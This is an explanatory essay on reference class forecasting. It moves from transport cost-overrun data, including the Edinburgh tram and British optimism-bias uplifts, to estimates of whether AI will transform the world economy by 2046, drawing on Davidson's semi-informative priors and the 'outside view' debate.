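His records showed that railways had cost an average of 44.7% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. In 2004 consultants used his figures to check the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had added about 25% for risk to a basic estimate of £255 million, for a total of roughly £320 million. But half of the 46 railways in the class had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. The tram line would therefore need a budget of £357 million to have a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million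 to have an 80% chance. Edinburgh later built a different line from parts of two planned routes, so nobody can check the forecast exactly. That line opened in 2014 and cost £776 million, against a budget of £545 million.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 major projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the government made the method compulsory in 2003. The 38% figure came from a Treasury review, because the original records no longer existed. Raising a project's budget shrinks its overrun even if the project costs just as much. The result is good evidence that budgets became more realistic, but not that Britain learned to build more cheaply.

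People can forecast from a reference class of past projects without agreeing on why those projects overran. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, reports that the critic Love accused Flyvbjerg of having "fooled many people" into blaming delusion or deception for overruns. Even if Love is right about the causes, the forecasts can still work as long as those causes continue.

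The method suits transport because there are many finished projects with records of both the estimated and final cost. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), a report for the British government, expanded the classes to 355 railways, 977 roads and 117 bridges and tunnels. According to the report, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for a useful forecast. But the classes contain only completed projects, so classes like these could not have shown Kahneman's team that it had a 40% chance of giving up.

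Even in transport, the choice of class matters. The median overrun was 20% for bridges and tunnels worldwide but 51% for the six British ones. A British planner has to choose between a large class of foreign projects and a tiny class of local ones. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) describes the same trade-off in business forecasting and quotes Lovallo and Kahneman's remark that finding the right class "involves both art and science."

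Adding cases doesn't always help, either. The 2020 update had data on 5,294 more rail projects but left them out of its cost forecasts for new railways, because most were small maintenance and improvement jobs.

### One question in four classes

Will AI, by the end of 2046, change the world economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did? Here are four reference classes people could use to answer this, with rough calculations.

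**Ambitious research goals.** Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI for 70 years, since 1956. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, lists 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually reached, with a median time of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so the median doesn't show that human-level AI is almost due. To allow for the missing failures, Davidson also gives a conservative estimate of a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, or about 5% every twenty years.

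**General-purpose technologies** are those that spread through most industries, such as steam power, electricity and computers. They changed the economy slowly. Steam did little for British productivity until about 1830, some sixty years after James Watt's patent. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, and did not pass half until around 1920. None of the three transformed the world economy within twenty years of its introduction. From those three cases, the rule of succession gives the next such technology a 20% chance of doing so. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies, going back to the domestication of plants. If none of those transformed the economy within twenty years either, the chance falls to 4%.

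The starting point of the twenty years also matters. Someone asking about electric motors in 1899 should have expected far more change over the next two decades than someone asking in 1882. AI has already existed for 70 years, so counting from a technology's introduction may underestimate how quickly AI will bring change.

**Claims that the present era is exceptional.** People in many periods have believed they were living at a turning point. If farming and industry are the only two economic transformations of the past 12,000 years, then there have been two in 600 twenty-year periods, or 0.3%. But technology changes much faster now than it did in the Stone Age. Davidson also assumes two transformations but counts technological progress instead of years, which gives a chance of another transformation of up to 1 in 130 a year, or 14% over twenty years.

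**Meetings with a more capable group.** Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Neanderthals died out within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. But the less powerful side didn't always lose. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and it industrialized so quickly that it defeated Russia in 1905. These meetings usually brought enormous change, though the examples may be skewed because conquests are easier to remember than uneventful contacts. More importantly, every case begins after the more capable group has arrived, so this class can suggest what highly capable AI might do to the economy, but not whether anyone will build it by 2046.

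| Reference class | Chance of transformation by 2046 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals | About 5% |
| General-purpose technologies | 20% with three cases, 4% with 24 |
| Claims that the era is exceptional | 0.3% counting years, up to 14% counting progress |
| Meetings with a more capable group | High, but only if such AI arrives in time |

The answers in the first three rows differ by a factor of about 60. Much of that spread comes from choices made *within* a reference class, such as how many technologies to list or whether to count years or progress.

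### Davidson's calculation

Davidson's report is the most explicit attempt to turn such classes into a forecast. It is about AGI, which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI did not exist yet.

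He began with the rule of succession, treating each year from 1957 to 2020 as a failed trial. That gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for such a difficult project. He therefore extended the rule so that the user chooses four things:

- the chance of success in the first trial
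- how quickly that chance should fall after failures
- when to start counting
- what counts as a trial, such as a year or a given increase in computation

Suppose the chance in the first year is 1/*N*, and nobody has succeeded after *n* years. With Davidson's usual choice for how quickly the chance falls, the probability of success within the next *m* years is

*m* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

The rule of succession is the special case where *N* = 2, which gives 16 ÷ (2 + 64 + 15), or 20%. With *N* = 300, Davidson's preferred value, the result is 16/379, or 4.2%. He used four reference classes to decide what *N* should be:

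| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% | Most informative |
| Important technologies that people were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
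| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

The class of mathematical conjectures had the best data, but Davidson doubted that solving a conjecture was much like building AGI. The base rate for conjectures is also outdated, because it describes mathematics before the results of 2026.

Changing what counts as a trial also changed the forecast. Davidson's central figure was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computation. Researchers and computation were both increasing quickly, so counting either one gave him many more expected "trials" between 2021 and 2036 than counting years did. Starting the count in 2000, when computers roughly as powerful as a brain first became affordable, gave a highest estimate of 28%. Starting in 5000 BC and counting every year equally gave about 0.2%, even with a fairly high starting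 chance of 1 in 100. His overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. The objection to the term is fair, but Davidson could state the same assumption as a chance of success within fifty or a hundred years. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* raises the harder problem that the method should work equally well for other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading. Davidson had already noted that if ten such technologies each had a starting chance of 1 in 50, we should expect one or two of them within the first ten years, which seems too many. He therefore used this class only to set an upper limit. His reviewers suggested further classes, including ancient ambitions such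 as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon, but he did not work out what they would imply.

His forecast is now mainly of historical interest because he deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his probabilities for the next few years too high, since the best systems were nowhere near human level. Today the omission probably makes them too low, because AI systems prove major theorems and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

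People who agree completely about recent progress can still disagree about AGI because they started from different reference classes. Suppose, to use an invented number, that the progress since 2021 is 20 times more likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't. Starting probabilities of 0.5%, 4.2% and 12% then become 9%, 47% and 73%.

### Reference class tennis

When people disagree about which reference class to use, each side can keep answering the other's base rate with its own, which forecasters call reference class tennis. Two well-known opponents are the economist Robin Hanson, who favors an outside view for difficult questions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a cautious forecast from a case's details is better when the case is unlike anything before it.

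Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in 2021 that people should stop using the term "outside view". He had heard it applied to extrapolating trends, trusting experts, correcting for supposed biases and rejecting ideas because they sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people were giving these other methods credit that reference class forecasting had earned in tests. He didn't object to the methods themselves, but wanted people to name the one they were using.

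He also answered the argument that we must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen AI improve rapidly beyond human level. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if we had seen it happen many times.

Yudkowsky doubted that a new name would help, because people could pick a class that gave the answer they wanted and call that reference class forecasting. He proposed that an argument is only an analogy if the new case differs more from the past cases than they differ from one another. By this test, most comparisons between AI and earlier technologies are analogies. Another forecaster replied that analogy and reference class forecasting differ in degree, since even predicting this year's Christmas shopping from previous years requires judging that the years are similar.

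The researcher Ben Garfinkel defended the term "outside view" because, in his experience, people who used it were usually reasoning from past cases or trends and made clear which ones. He thought the problem was the word "the," which implies that there is only one outside view, and he was happy with "an outside view" instead. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel disagree about how people use the term, and neither had counted examples. But both want speakers to identify their reference class, which would prevent most of the confusion. Readers can't check the claim that "the outside view makes this unlikely" until the speaker restates it as something like "none of 24 general-purpose technologies did this in twenty years," which is easy to dispute.

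### Using several classes

Luke Muehlhauser recommended in 2013 that people combine several reference classes, give more weight to the more relevant ones and then adjust for details of the case. Someone choosing a restaurant might predict how much they'll enjoy it by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and how much they like Asian food. If they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, they should adjust that prediction, however good the reviews are.

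David Manheim, an experienced forecaster, gives similar advice in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), using the example of estimating how long Kim Jong-un will live. A demographer might look at North Korean men, whose life expectancy he gives as 68. A family doctor might look at Kim's father, who reached 70, and grandfather, who reached 82. A political scientist might look at dictators of small nuclear powers who had seen Muammar Gaddafi die after giving up his weapons program, but that class has only one member. Each class reflects a different theory of what is likely to kill Kim.

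Manheim guessed that Hanson would put AI in the class of supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. AI no longer fits that class because it now attracts enormous investment. Manheim thought Yudkowsky might compare AI to the evolution of intelligence, but much faster.

Combining classes still requires judgment. The simple average of 5% for research goals, 20% for general-purpose technologies and 0.3% for exceptional eras is about 8%. Another common method, multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root, gives about 3%. Adding another class that closely resembles one of these would change both answers without adding much evidence.

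When commenters asked how to choose the weights, Manheim replied that weights were better than nothing, but that a good causal model was more important. For example, a forecaster who treats a share price as a random walk should look at how much similar shares usually move, not at what their prices were. Similarly, someone who thinks AI will spread as fast as businesses can reorganize should study how electric motors spread, while someone who thinks it will mostly do research should study how discoveries affect growth.

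### Choosing a class

A good reference class should meet four conditions. Forecasters should choose it before they know what answer it will give. The process that produced the past outcomes should also be at work in the new case. The class should contain enough cases, and small changes to its definition should not change the answer much.

| Condition | Cost of a new railway | AI transforming the economy |
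|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance | Yes, the British government publishes its classes | Rarely, since debaters usually know where each class leads |
| Same process | Probably, since planners still underestimate costs | Disputed, because people disagree about whether AI is more like a tool, a worker or a new species |
| Enough cases | 355 railways | Two transformations, or between three and 24 technologies |
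| Stable answer | Partly | No, it ranges from 0.3% to 14% within a single class |

The railway class only partly meets the last condition, because the median overrun fell from 40% to 19% when the government added more data. The overrun that only a fifth of projects exceeded hardly changed, rising from 57% to 60%. So a class can be a good guide to how much money to hold in reserve even if it predicts the most likely cost poorly.

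Big questions about AI usually meet none of the four conditions. Debaters could at least meet the first by agreeing on a reference class, and on how to score it, before anyone looks up the results.

Track records are more reliable guides to narrower questions. A company that wants to know whether its new data center will stay within budget can start with the 149 building projects in the British government's data. Half of them overran their budgets by more than 13%, and a fifth by more than 84%. Most were buildings such as stations, offices and museums, so the company should switch to records of data centers once it has 20 or 30.
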